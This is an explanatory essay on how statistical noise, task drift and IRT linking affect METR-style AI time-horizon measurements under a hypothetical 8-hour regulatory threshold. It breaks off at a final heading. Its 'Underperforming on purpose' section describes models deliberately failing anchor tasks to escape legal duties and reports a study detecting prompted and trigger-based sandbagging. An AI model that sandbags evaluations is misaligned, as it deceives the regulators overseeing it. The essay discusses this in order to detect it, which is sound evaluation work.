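METR's note on its modelling assumptions compares experts' advance estimates of task length with successful timed attempts at the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4 of the task's true length. For a task estimated at 8 hours, that means a range from 2 to 32 hours. Single timed attempts are only somewhat more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of about 3. Averaging four successful attempts per task reduces that factor to about 1.6.

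The estimates for the hardest tasks may be less accurate than these figures suggest. METR could only check estimates for tasks that somebody had completed, and some tasks have only an estimate because nobody completed them.

Averaging over many tasks also reduces the error, provided the errors are independent. METR's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings for a single estimate, so the average error across 26 estimated tasks would have a standard deviation of 1.5/√26, or 0.3 doublings. An error of that size would turn 7 hours into 8.6. If the experts tend to err in the same direction, for example because they all forget how long it takes to track down a bug, averaging will not remove that shared error.

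METR treats the human times as exact when it calculates its published intervals. Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this makes the intervals too narrow. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times, the intervals widened by 14%. That is a modest change, since the choice of tasks already makes the intervals so wide. Errors that push every result in the same direction are more worrying for a law.

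### Why noise favours the strongest models

Even random errors in human times inflate the strongest models' results. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are in that group because someone overestimated how long they take. They are easier than tasks that really take that long, so the fitted curve of difficulty against human time rises too slowly at the long end and converts a strong model's ability into too many hours.

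As a rough example, suppose the true lengths of the tasks in a suite have a standard deviation of 3 doublings and the errors in the measured lengths have a standard deviation of 1. The fitted slope is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the true slope. If the average task takes one hour, a model with a true time horizon of 8 hours is 3 doublings above the average. Its measured horizon would be 3/0.9, or 3.33, doublings above the average, which is 10.1 hours.

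METR estimated the effect on its real data in two ways. The simpler was to treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, which would reduce a 9-hour horizon to between 7.7 and 8.1 hours. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours after the cap, so gross overestimates of long tasks cannot fully explain their high results. But the cap doesn't correct errors in shorter tasks, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six. It would also be a poor permanent rule for a law with an 8-hour threshold, because it removes the differences between tasks longer than 8 hours.

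The other method is called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but anyone can add more. METR added random errors of various sizes to the recorded times, created 200 altered datasets for each size, and fitted the time horizons again. It then described the average effect with

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and k is fitted to the simulations. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without any noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise raises the horizon by 57%, so removing the noise lowers it by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

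METR repeated the exercise with other curves and with its private tasks alone. These are the noise-adjusted 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, with the size of the adjustment in brackets:

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
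| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

Every figure in the table is below 8 hours, while METR's published result was well above that. Under the hypothetical law, two experts could both cite METR in court, one testifying that the model's time horizon was measured at 12 hours and the other that it was measured at less than 7.

The adjustment is too uncertain to use as an official correction. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For the strongest models, METR could not rule out a correct reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the added noise made little difference to the 50% horizon, probably because these models were further from the upper end of the suite.

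The common slope, however, needed an adjustment of only 6%, presumably because errors in the longest tasks cannot flatten one strong model's curve when all models share the slope. A regulator that chose a common slope for its better predictions would also get a result much less sensitive to errors in the human times.

### What about the people who failed?

METR averages only the successful human attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 timed attempts on their longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded.

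Leaving out failed attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose one person finishes a task in 4 hours, another in 9, and a third gives up after 12. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 6 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 12 hours, the mean for all three is at least 7.6 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28–47%.

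METR (2026) excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a related concern that METR's participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. Someone who stopped because the pay was not worth another day's work may still have been able to finish the task.

But this does not justify dropping the attempt. Someone who needs 14 hours has more opportunities to lose patience than someone who needs 6, so the people who finish will tend to be the fast ones, even if everyone who quits does so out of boredom. METR's objection is stronger for people who misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after an hour, because their attempts provide almost no evidence of the task's length. A regulator should therefore record why each attempt ended, so that it can treat the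 two kinds of failure differently.

For Claude Opus 4.6, correcting for failures raises the estimate and correcting for noise lowers it. Raising the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes by 28–47% to correct for failures gives 9.8 to 11.2 hours, which is above the line again. Multiplying the two corrections is crude because they come from separate analyses, but it shows that even the direction of the overall error is in doubt.

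There may be other biases that nobody can yet measure. If METR tends to give its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its recorded times understate how long the long tasks take relative to the short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR and warns that such a bias could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

The definition of a time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its own participants, and that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. No experiment can show which convention is correct. If a law specifies "8 hours" but not whose hours, the regulator has to choose.

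### Re-time the tasks, or fix the line?

The regulator could keep the line stable in two ways. It could time people on its tasks again at every refresh, so that an hour always means an hour of current professionals' work. Or it could convert 8 hours into an ability once, when the law takes effect, and use that ability as the line from then on.

Timing people properly would greatly improve the estimates. By METR's noise figures, four successful attempts at each of 31 long tasks would reduce the average random error to about 0.1 doublings, or 7%. If the tasks take 12 hours on average, the successful attempts would require about 1,500 hours of work. If half of all attempts fail and the failures last as long as the successes, the total would be about 3,000 hours, compared with the 2,529 hours Kwa and colleagues needed for their whole first suite. A government agency could afford this, but longer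 tasks would require more hours. On the same assumptions, thirty 40-hour tasks would take 9,600 hours.

The greater problem is that re-timing the tasks changes the linked ability at which a developer's duties begin. The model with a linked ability of 2.9 had a time horizon of 9.0 hours on the curve in the first table. If new timings show that people take 20% less time than recorded at every task length, the model's time horizon falls to 7.2 hours and its developer no longer has those duties, although the model and the tasks are the same.

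The new timings might be more accurate, or the regulator might have hired faster people. Timings also depend on whether participants use AI. If the regulator lets them use AI tools, as they would in their jobs, human times will shrink as the tools improve, and models' time horizons could then fall because AI had got better. If it forbids the tools, it will have to find people who still work without them.

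If the legal threshold is a fixed ability, new human timings don't affect the legal result. The regulator looks up 8 hours on the original curve, gets 2.8, and compares every later model's linked ability with 2.8, so the model at 2.9 remains covered. New tasks don't need human times for this comparison. "8 hours" becomes a rough description of what an ability of 2.8 means.

Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for this approach. They suggest plotting abilities directly when it is unclear whether time horizons measure what they should, though they would no longer call the result a time horizon if the curve is not straight. METR advised that consistency mattered most for human times, and a fixed ability is as consistent as the link allows.

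Fixing the legal line at an ability score makes any mistake in the original conversion permanent. If tasks recorded as taking 8 hours really took 6, the law would apply from 6 hours for as long as the line stood. The "8-hour" label could also become misleading as working methods change, and a legislature that chose hours because people understand them might object to a line set at a score of 2.8. The line would also depend entirely on the links between versions of the task suite, with no outside measure to correct them.

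Fixing the ability still seems better for deciding who has legal duties. A permanent 25% error in the label would be unfortunate, but it would apply equally to all developers, and they could plan around it. A line that moves with each group of participants would be much harder to plan for. The regulator should therefore spend most of its timing budget before the line takes effect, on tasks of roughly 4 to 16 hours, with several successful attempts at each.

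The regulator should also time people on a sample of the new tasks at every refresh. Those timings would keep the conversion to hours accurate and could expose a bad link. If the new tasks all appear harder for AI than old tasks of the same measured length, either the regulator has chosen unusually hard tasks or something has gone wrong with the anchors.

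## What makes anchor tasks drift, and how can drift be caught?

A legal threshold defined as an ability level depends on IRT links between rounds of testing. Moses points out that these links assume each shared task is equally difficult in every round. An anchor task can break this assumption even if its text stays the same. It drifts when it becomes easier or harder relative to other tasks for reasons other than a change in the models' general ability.

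School tests have the same problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks US pupils' attainment, used one question about acid rain in four science tests between 1978 and 1988. Kolen reports in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the question became easier, presumably because the news covered acid rain more and not because pupils knew more science. Kolen adds that questions can become harder as their content goes out of date.

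### One leaked anchor

The five anchors in the earlier example appeared 0.3 doublings harder on average on the new scale, so the link lowered a new result of 9.1 hours to 7.4 hours. Suppose the solution to the fifth anchor leaks into the new models' training data. They pass it far more often, and its difficulty on the new scale falls from 8.1 to 6.6, compared with 8 on the old scale. The five differences become 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and −1.4, which average zero. The link then subtracts nothing, so the model's result stays at 9.1 hours, which is high enough to give its developer legal duties.

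A developer's model can get a higher result even if it never saw the anchor tasks. The regulator applies the same link constant to every new model, so if other companies' models memorized those tasks, every new model's result rises.

The regulator could use the median difference instead of the average. The median is still 0.3, which restores the result of 7.4 hours. Or it could drop the fifth anchor and average the other four differences, which gives 0.35 and a result of 7.2 hours. With the median, nobody has to decide which anchor is faulty, but the method works only while most anchors are sound. It is also less precise when no anchor has drifted. With many anchors and bell-shaped errors, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the average's.

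### Which way does each cause push?

An anchor that becomes easier raises every linked result, and an anchor that becomes harder lowers every linked result.

| Cause | Anchor becomes | Linked results go |
|---|---|---|
| Its solution leaks into training data | Easier | Up |
| Developers train mainly on similar tasks | Easier | Up |
| Software or a website it depends on changes | Usually harder | Usually down |
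| The regulator repairs a scorer that rejected good answers | Easier | Up |
| The regulator repairs a scorer that accepted bad answers | Harder | Down |
| Agent tools improve | Easier | Up |
| Models fail it on purpose | Harder | Down |

Training on similar tasks is the hardest cause of drift to judge, because some of the improvement is real. If most anchors are programming puzzles and developers train heavily on such puzzles, the models do get better at them. But the link becomes inaccurate, because it is calculated as if the models had improved at everything the suite measures.

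Changes in outside software are easier to prevent. A task may require the model to install a package or read a web page, and it can become impossible when the package changes or the page disappears. Occasionally the task becomes easier, for example if a new version of the package includes a function that completes most of the task. The regulator can prevent these changes by storing copies of everything a task needs. It can also re-run a reference model that used to pass the task. If the model now fails every time, the task has probably broken.

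Repairing a task's scorer changes the task slightly, but the regulator can still use it as an anchor if it saved the models' old answers and rescores them. This doesn't work if the repair also changed the instructions, because the old models answered a different question.

Better agent tools can raise results on every task, so the anchors may not look unusual. METR's change of test software showed that tools can affect results even when the tasks and models stay the same. A legislature might want results to reflect the best current tools, because those are what people will use. The regulator would still need to run some reference models with both the old and the new tools, or it would mistake progress in tools for progress in models.

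### The 1986 reading anomaly

In the best-known case where changed test conditions looked like changed ability, NAEP reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell steeply between 1984 and 1986. NAEP's director said that if the drop were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Scores for 13-year-olds looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline in other tests.

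NAEP's staff looked for a mistake and ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). They could not rule out the many small changes to the test as a cause, and they could not tell from the existing data how much those changes had mattered.

The US Education Department also appointed a panel of experts. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions. The panel thought these changes had probably hurt weaker readers. It also suspected the 1984 scores were unusually high, because more weak students may have dropped out of school that year. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the panel, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and that schools were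 teaching less phonics. The chairman replied that changes in curriculum "just don't happen that fast".

To get better evidence, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to pupils in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined only slightly in 1986 and had recovered by 1988. They thought the large drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, and their report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The report also called the results "not fully understood", and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend, according to Rothman (1990) in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*.

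By then, NAEP had already split into two tests because of the anomaly. Kolen describes a main test that can change with the curriculum and a long-term test that reuses the same booklets and procedures. NAEP also keeps questions together in fixed blocks. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that the program prefers to link tests through equivalent groups of pupils where possible, because linking through shared questions assumes that a question measures the same thing in any setting.

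An AI model's test conditions are its prompt, tools, time limit and computation limit. If a regulator raised the computation limit for a new suite, the old anchors could become easier, and every linked result would rise.

During the refresh, a regulator should run the same models on the anchors under both old and new conditions before it publishes any results. NAEP could leave a puzzling year out of its trend and publish an explanation four years later, in 1990, but a regulator can't leave a developer's legal duties undecided for that long.

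### Did public tasks inflate Claude Opus 4.6's result?

Some of METR's tasks are public, so METR could check for leaks by calculating time horizons with and without them. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, sometimes up and sometimes down. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a fall of 0.74 doublings that would take the model below the eight-hour line.

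Nearly all of the effect came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. These are the four that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not always pass:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Solving coding problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting how results change with scale | 25% | 86% |
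| Repairing a model's faulty embedding | 50% | 100% |

A leak could produce these numbers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the numbers more likely reflect skill at optimization, which RE-Bench tasks require, since Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimization tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a model's result.

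That explanation is plausible, since memorizing RE-Bench would not help a model with other optimization problems. But leaving out the public tasks removes RE-Bench entirely, which changes the mix of work as well as the risk of leaks, so the difference between the 12-hour and 7-hour figures does not isolate the effect of leaks.

Even if METR is right, RE-Bench tasks would be poor anchors. Models like Opus 4.6 would make them look easier relative to the rest of the suite, and every linked result would rise, whether the models had seen the solutions or were just good at optimization. The regulator should retire a leaked task, but if the models have really improved at optimization, it should keep the task in the suite and add anchors from other kinds of work. To find out which has happened, it could write new, private optimization tasks of the same length. Models that had memorized the old solutions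 would do much worse on the new tasks.

### Underperforming on purpose

A developer that wants to avoid duties under the eight-hour law would gain more if its models failed the anchors than if it trained on them, because training would raise its result. Suppose that nothing has leaked, but some models deliberately fail the fifth anchor so often that its new difficulty rises from 8.1 to 9.6. This doubles the average shift from 0.3 to 0.6. A model that measures 9.4 on the new scale then converts to 7.4 hours instead of the correct 9.1, so the law no longer covers it.

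One developer could do this only if its models supplied much of the data on that anchor and could recognize it. A task becomes easier to recognize each time the regulator reuses it, so the regulator should keep secret which tasks are anchors.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026, tried to detect it from the pattern of a model's answers. The study fitted the two-parameter formula separately to each of its eight safety tests.

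The sandbagging experiment used 196 requests for harmful help and counted a refusal as a pass. The researchers told models that this was an evaluation and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. Some runs applied the instruction to every question, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The models were therefore pretending to be safer than usual rather than less capable, but the statistical problem is similar because either way the answers misrepresent how the model normally behaves.

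The researchers first used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is for its ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a poor score. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine models, the statistic detected 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because the results of such a model resemble those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

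Comparing a model's ability on 40 questions with its past record worked better for those runs, detecting 84% of them. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of runs of each type.

The researchers also looked for swapped models by putting 500 questions to each of 16 online model services and comparing the answers with stored ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The other two services appeared to offer the same model under different names, and the method rightly did not separate them.

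One service had changed noticeably. Its answers to a truthfulness test differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions, compared with the 2.0% the researchers expected from chance. A regulator that uses a reference model through a developer's service needs this kind of check, because if the developer replaces the model without notice, the change in results could look like a change in the tasks.

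These results are encouraging for anchor tasks, because a model that fails only the anchors shows the kind of selective pattern that the person-fit statistic usually detected. Halving the number of questions to about 100 made little difference. But the sandbagging models were following simple prompts, and the researchers warn that models trained to deceive may be harder to detect. Because the false-alarm rate was 10%, the regulator should also treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

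The hardest case is a new model that consistently performs like a weaker one. It has no past record for comparison, and person-fit statistics are poor at detecting uniform underperformance. The regulator could compare the official result with the model's scores on other tests and with what paying customers report, but it couldn't determine the model's true time horizon from a suspicious gap.

### Finding the anchors that moved

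The regulator can start by plotting each anchor's new difficulty against its old difficulty. Without drift, the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1. In the leak example, four anchors lie near a line 0.3 doublings above the line where old and new difficulty are equal, and the fifth lies 1.7 doublings below the line through those four. The plot can also reveal a pattern among several anchors, such as all the cybersecurity tasks lying below the line that the other anchors follow.

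For a decision that a developer may challenge, the regulator also needs a number. *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items* applies the following statistic to the Rasch formula and extends it to more complex ones:

robust z = (anchor's difference − median difference) / (0.74 × interquartile range)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the differences. Multiplying it by 0.74 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the differences follow a bell curve. A common cut-off for the robust z is 1.96 in either direction. In the leak example, the median is 0.3 and the interquartile range is 0.2, so the fifth anchor has a robust z of −1.7/0.148, or about −11, while the others are all within 1.4 of zero.

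An ordinary z statistic, which uses the average and the standard deviation, would miss the leak. The leaked anchor pulls the average towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so its z is only −1.8. With five anchors, an ordinary z can never exceed about 1.8 in either direction, however far one of them moves.

The robust statistic can make a harmless difference look extreme when most anchors agree closely, because the interquartile range is then tiny. Testing programmes therefore often look at the size of the drift as well. *How much item drift is too much?* describes the common practice of comparing each anchor's fixed difficulty with the value estimated from the new data alone, and no longer fixing the difficulty if the two differ too much. Cut-offs are often between 0.3 and 0.5 Rasch units, which is 0.5 to 0.9 doublings with the slope from the GPT-5 example.

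Exam researchers also check whether a question favours one group, a problem they call differential item functioning. They compare people of equal ability from two groups and see whether one group passes the question more often. For AI, the groups could be models trained before and after a task's solution became public, or one developer's models and everyone else's.

*Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) finds such questions while calculating the link. Its method reduces the influence of questions that are far from the rest and flags them at a chosen false-alarm rate. No one has to name trustworthy anchors in advance, which would suit a regulator that doesn't know what has leaked.

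The main obstacle is the small number of models. For a model whose ability equals the fifth anchor's old difficulty, a drift of 1.7 doublings raises the chance of success from 50% to about 72%. The regulator would need about 36 models in each group for that gap to be twice its standard error, and many more if the drift were smaller.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI tests often differ from the human data for which researchers developed standard IRT methods. In an example from the AI Security Institute's study, researchers split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one test, the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 28% of that steepness in the other. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68%. An anchor can therefore seem to drift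 just because different models attempted it.

None of these statistics helps if most anchors drift together. If leaks made all five anchors 0.3 doublings easier, the average shift would be zero, the points would still lie along a straight line, and no anchor would be an outlier. Using the median would not help either. Reference models frozen before the leak could reveal the problem, because the anchors would be as hard for them as before. For the same reason, the regulator should watch reference models near the legal line. Their linked results should hardly move, so if several cross 8 hours at the same refresh, the link is probably wrong.

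### Removing anchors without choosing the result

A regulator that finds a drifted anchor can stop using it for the link. He and Cui (2020), in *Evaluating Robust Scale Transformation Methods With Multiple Outlying Common Items*, warn that this can make the link more accurate but leave the anchors with the wrong mix of content. Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, raises a similar concern about tests with only a few questions of one format. If the leaked task is the only cybersecurity anchor, the link no longer covers cybersecurity after that task is removed.

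The cause of the drift may also be unclear. Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, points out that an exam question may have become easier because teaching improved. Removing it could then discard evidence of real learning. A regulator that removed RE-Bench tasks because Opus 4.6 did so well on them might likewise discard evidence of real improvement in AI capability.

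A more serious danger is that whoever removes anchors after seeing the results can choose the outcome. With the five original anchors and no leak, a measurement of 9.2 on the new scale converts to just under 8 hours. Removing the fourth anchor, which shifted most, raises this to 8.2 hours, so the law applies, while removing only the fifth, which shifted least, lowers it to 7.7. An analyst who wanted either result could probably find something odd about the task whose removal would produce it, and might do so in good faith.

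A rule that the regulator publishes before the refresh would prevent this. With a cut-off of 1.96, for instance, both anchors would stay, because their robust z values are 1.4 and −1.4. The rule should also include a minimum drift for removing an anchor, a limit on how many anchors the regulator can remove, and a method for keeping the mix of work balanced. Staff should apply the rule before anyone calculates the new models' linked results. If they find a fault the rule doesn't cover, such as a broken website, they should publish the results with and without that anchor.

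The rule must treat anchors that became easier and anchors that became harder alike. A regulator that checked only for leaks would remove the easier ones and keep the harder ones, which would lower every linked result. Developers near the regulatory threshold would benefit and have no reason to complain.

Removing many anchors may bring little benefit. Steedle (2022), in *Finding Stability*, compared five methods of detecting drift on exams from the testing organization ACT. A separate equating with random groups of candidates showed what the results should have been. Two of the methods had similarly low errors while removing relatively few questions.

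The regulator will also need replacements for the anchors it removes. The 1990 NAEP report recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive tests. Under the same rule, a replacement would not be ready until the next refresh at the earliest, so the regulator should start with more anchors than it needs.

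## How uncertain is a linked result, and do errors build up over several refreshes?

The five anchors in the IRT example gave a link constant of −0.3, which converted a new result of 9.1 hours into 7.4 hours on the old scale. Both the new result and the link constant are estimates. The new result may be wrong because the model was lucky with the tasks it attempted (measurement error), and the link constant may also be wrong (linking error).

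### Measurement error and linking error

The anchors appeared 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 doublings harder on the new scale. The more such differences disagree, the less certain their average is:

linking error = s / √m

The linking error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of anchors. With s = 0.158 and m = 5, the linking error is 0.07 doublings, or about 5%.

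Five anchors give only a rough estimate of s. After the usual correction for a small sample, the 95% interval for the link constant runs from −0.5 to −0.1. That range alone would put the model's time horizon anywhere from 6.5 to 8.5 hours. The formula also assumes the anchors are unrelated, so two variants of one problem should not count as two anchors.

Measurement error is usually much larger. METR's version 1.1 interval for GPT-5, from 117 to 480 minutes, spans 2.04 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.52 doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine as follows:

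total error = √(measurement error² + linking error²)

For errors of 0.52 and 0.07, the total is still 0.52 after rounding. In a single result, the linking error hardly seems to matter.

The GPT-5 figure may overstate the measurement error that remains after linking. It includes the chance that the whole suite is unusually easy, which would raise every model's result, and the link is supposed to correct for that. METR calculates the intervals separately for each model, so they don't show how much of the error is shared across models.

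A rough calculation without that shared part still gives a large error. If the regulator knows every task's difficulty exactly, the Rasch formula with a slope of 0.565 per doubling gives

measurement error = 1 / √(0.565² × 0.25 × N)

for N unrelated tasks near the model's time horizon. Fifty such tasks give an error of 0.5 doublings, and an error of 0.3 would take about 140. METR's whole suite has 79 task families, many of them far from 8 hours.

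### Why the smaller error still matters

An error in the link constant moves every new result in the same direction, whereas measurement errors raise some models' results and lower others'. Suppose six models have linked results of 6.5, 7.2, 7.7, 8.4, 9.0 and 12 hours, so three are above the 8-hour line. If the link constant is 0.2 doublings too low, every result should be 15% higher, and five models belong above the line. If it is 0.2 doublings too high, only one model belongs above the line.

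Testing the models again would not reveal the error in the link constant. A developer that disputes its result could ask for more runs or tasks, which would reduce the measurement error, but the regulator would convert the new result with the same constant. Only better evidence about the link would help, such as more anchors or reference models. Twenty unrelated anchors whose results varied as much as those of the first five would halve the linking error to 0.035 doublings.

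Real linking errors may well be larger than 0.07. In METR's January comparison, the time horizons of the five 2025 models rose by 0.3 doublings on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If a regulator used that average as its link constant, the linking error would be 0.21/√5, or about 0.1. Including the two GPT-4 versions would raise the error to 0.25. A linking error of 0.2 per refresh therefore seems a reasonable working assumption, though seven models are too few to estimate it precisely.

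### Overlapping intervals and the paired bootstrap

METR's January revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 0.63 doublings. The model's intervals on the two suites (68 to 281 minutes and 117 to 480 minutes) overlap, but the change of suite may still have had an effect.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a weak test for a difference, even when the two measurements are independent. If they are equally precise, their 95% intervals overlap until the results differ by 3.92 times the standard error of either one, but a difference of 2.77 times is already significant at the 5% level.

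METR's two suites also share many tasks. If GPT-5 happens to be good at those tasks, both of its results are higher, and this luck largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference depends on the correlation between the errors in the two results. With no correlation, it would be 0.74 doublings, and GPT-5's rise would be unremarkable. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be 0.23 doublings, and the rise would be 2.7 times its standard error.

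Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. When METR compared the test software Vivaria and Inspect on the same tasks, GPT-4o's intervals overlapped heavily, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes in Vivaria and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes in Inspect, but a task-by-task comparison found a significant difference. Averaged over the five models in the comparison, scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31.

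A regulator can make the same kind of comparison for time horizons with a paired bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation. The paired version uses the same draw for both suites:

1. Draw task families at random from the two suites combined, allowing repeats, then draw tasks within each family and runs within each task.
2. Fit the time horizon on each suite using that draw. If a shared task comes up twice, count it twice in both fits.
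3. Record the difference between the two time horizons in doublings.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If that range excludes zero, chance in the choice of tasks and runs is an unlikely explanation for the change.

The same procedure can estimate the linking error. In each round, the regulator draws one set of tasks, uses it for all reference models, and recalculates the link constant. The standard deviation of those constants is the linking error. The regulator should also redraw the reference models, preferably a whole developer at a time, because models from the same developer tend to respond similarly to new tasks.

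### How PISA publishes its link error

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (OECD, 2019) gives a link error of 3.93 points for reading between 2015 and 2018. That is about a fifth of a school year, since the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts a year of schooling at roughly 20 points.

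The OECD adds this error when it calculates how uncertain a country's change in score is:

standard error of change = √(σ_new² + σ_old² + link error²)

The two σ terms are the standard errors of the country's scores in the two years. If each is 2.5 points, a change in reading between 2015 and 2018 has to exceed about 10 points to be significant, compared with 7 without the link error. The OECD omits the link error when it compares boys and girls within one country, because a shift in the scale affects both groups equally.

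To estimate the error, PISA's statisticians reanalyse the data from an earlier test together with newer data, then compare each country's new average with the one originally calculated. The link error is the spread of these differences across countries (OECD, *PISA 2022 Technical Report*, 2023). They use a measure of spread that a few unusual countries cannot dominate.

The five-anchor calculation estimates how uncertain the average shift is. PISA's method instead assumes that the average difference between the two analyses is zero and measures how far individual countries differ from zero. Until 2012, PISA used a method that reflected the choice of shared questions and was more like the anchor calculation.

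A regulator deciding about one model needs to account for both the uncertainty in the average shift and the variation between models. For METR's five 2025 models, the average shift has a standard error of 0.1 doublings, and individual models' shifts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.21. The shift for another model of the same kind is therefore uncertain by √(0.1² + 0.21²), or 0.23 doublings. Some of the variation between models comes from chance in the runs, so the regulator should not count that part again as measurement error.

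PISA's link errors vary irregularly with the time between assessments. When science scores are compared with those from 2018, the link error is 1.51 points for 2015 but 4.01 for 2012. PISA moved mainly to computers and changed its statistical model in 2015, which probably explains much of the gap. In reading, the error for 2009 is 3.52 points, slightly less than the error for 2015. A regulator should estimate a new linking error at every refresh instead of assuming that each refresh adds the same amount of error.

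When PISA changes its methods, the OECD does not recalculate past results. It keeps them and adds the extra uncertainty to comparisons over time.

The OECD uses simulation to estimate the link error for the share of pupils below a cut-off. It draws 500 possible errors, adds each one to every pupil's score and recalculates the share each time. A regulator could do the same for the AI models it tests and publish how many would have time horizons above 8 hours in each of the 500 cases.

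### How errors accumulate

If a regulator links each suite only to the one before it, a result on the fifth version passes through four links to reach the first. When the errors in those links are independent, some cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of links:

accumulated linking error = linking error per refresh × √(number of refreshes)

Four refreshes, each with an error of 0.2 doublings, therefore give a combined error of 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.32. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is about 1.4 months of progress.

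An error of 1.4 months is small for a researcher following the whole trend, because time horizons would have doubled about 13 times over four yearly refreshes. It is much more serious for a fixed legal threshold. A result of 8 hours on the fifth version could easily correspond to 6.1 or 10.6 hours on the first, and that range covers only one standard error in each direction.

Exam researchers have found similar accumulation in practice. In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) studied 44 administrations of the SAT. Score conversions that used a single link each time moved further from the official ones with every equating. They describe the process as a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended. In *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, Guo (2010) warns that the accumulated error can become appreciable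 even compared with the measurement error. Guo's formula updates the accumulated error after each equating using only summary statistics from earlier ones, so a testing programme could track it without reanalysing every old exam.

Systematic errors grow faster because they do not cancel. If leaked anchors or another recurring cause raises linked results by 0.1 doublings at every refresh, the errors simply add up. This table compares them with random errors that are twice as large at the start:

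| Refreshes | Random error of 0.2 per refresh | Systematic error of 0.1 per refresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

After nine refreshes, the systematic error would nearly double every result, so a model with a true time horizon of 4.3 hours would get a result of 8 hours. The formula for random errors would not show this, because it applies only to errors that are as likely to lower results as to raise them.

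### Chained links and direct links

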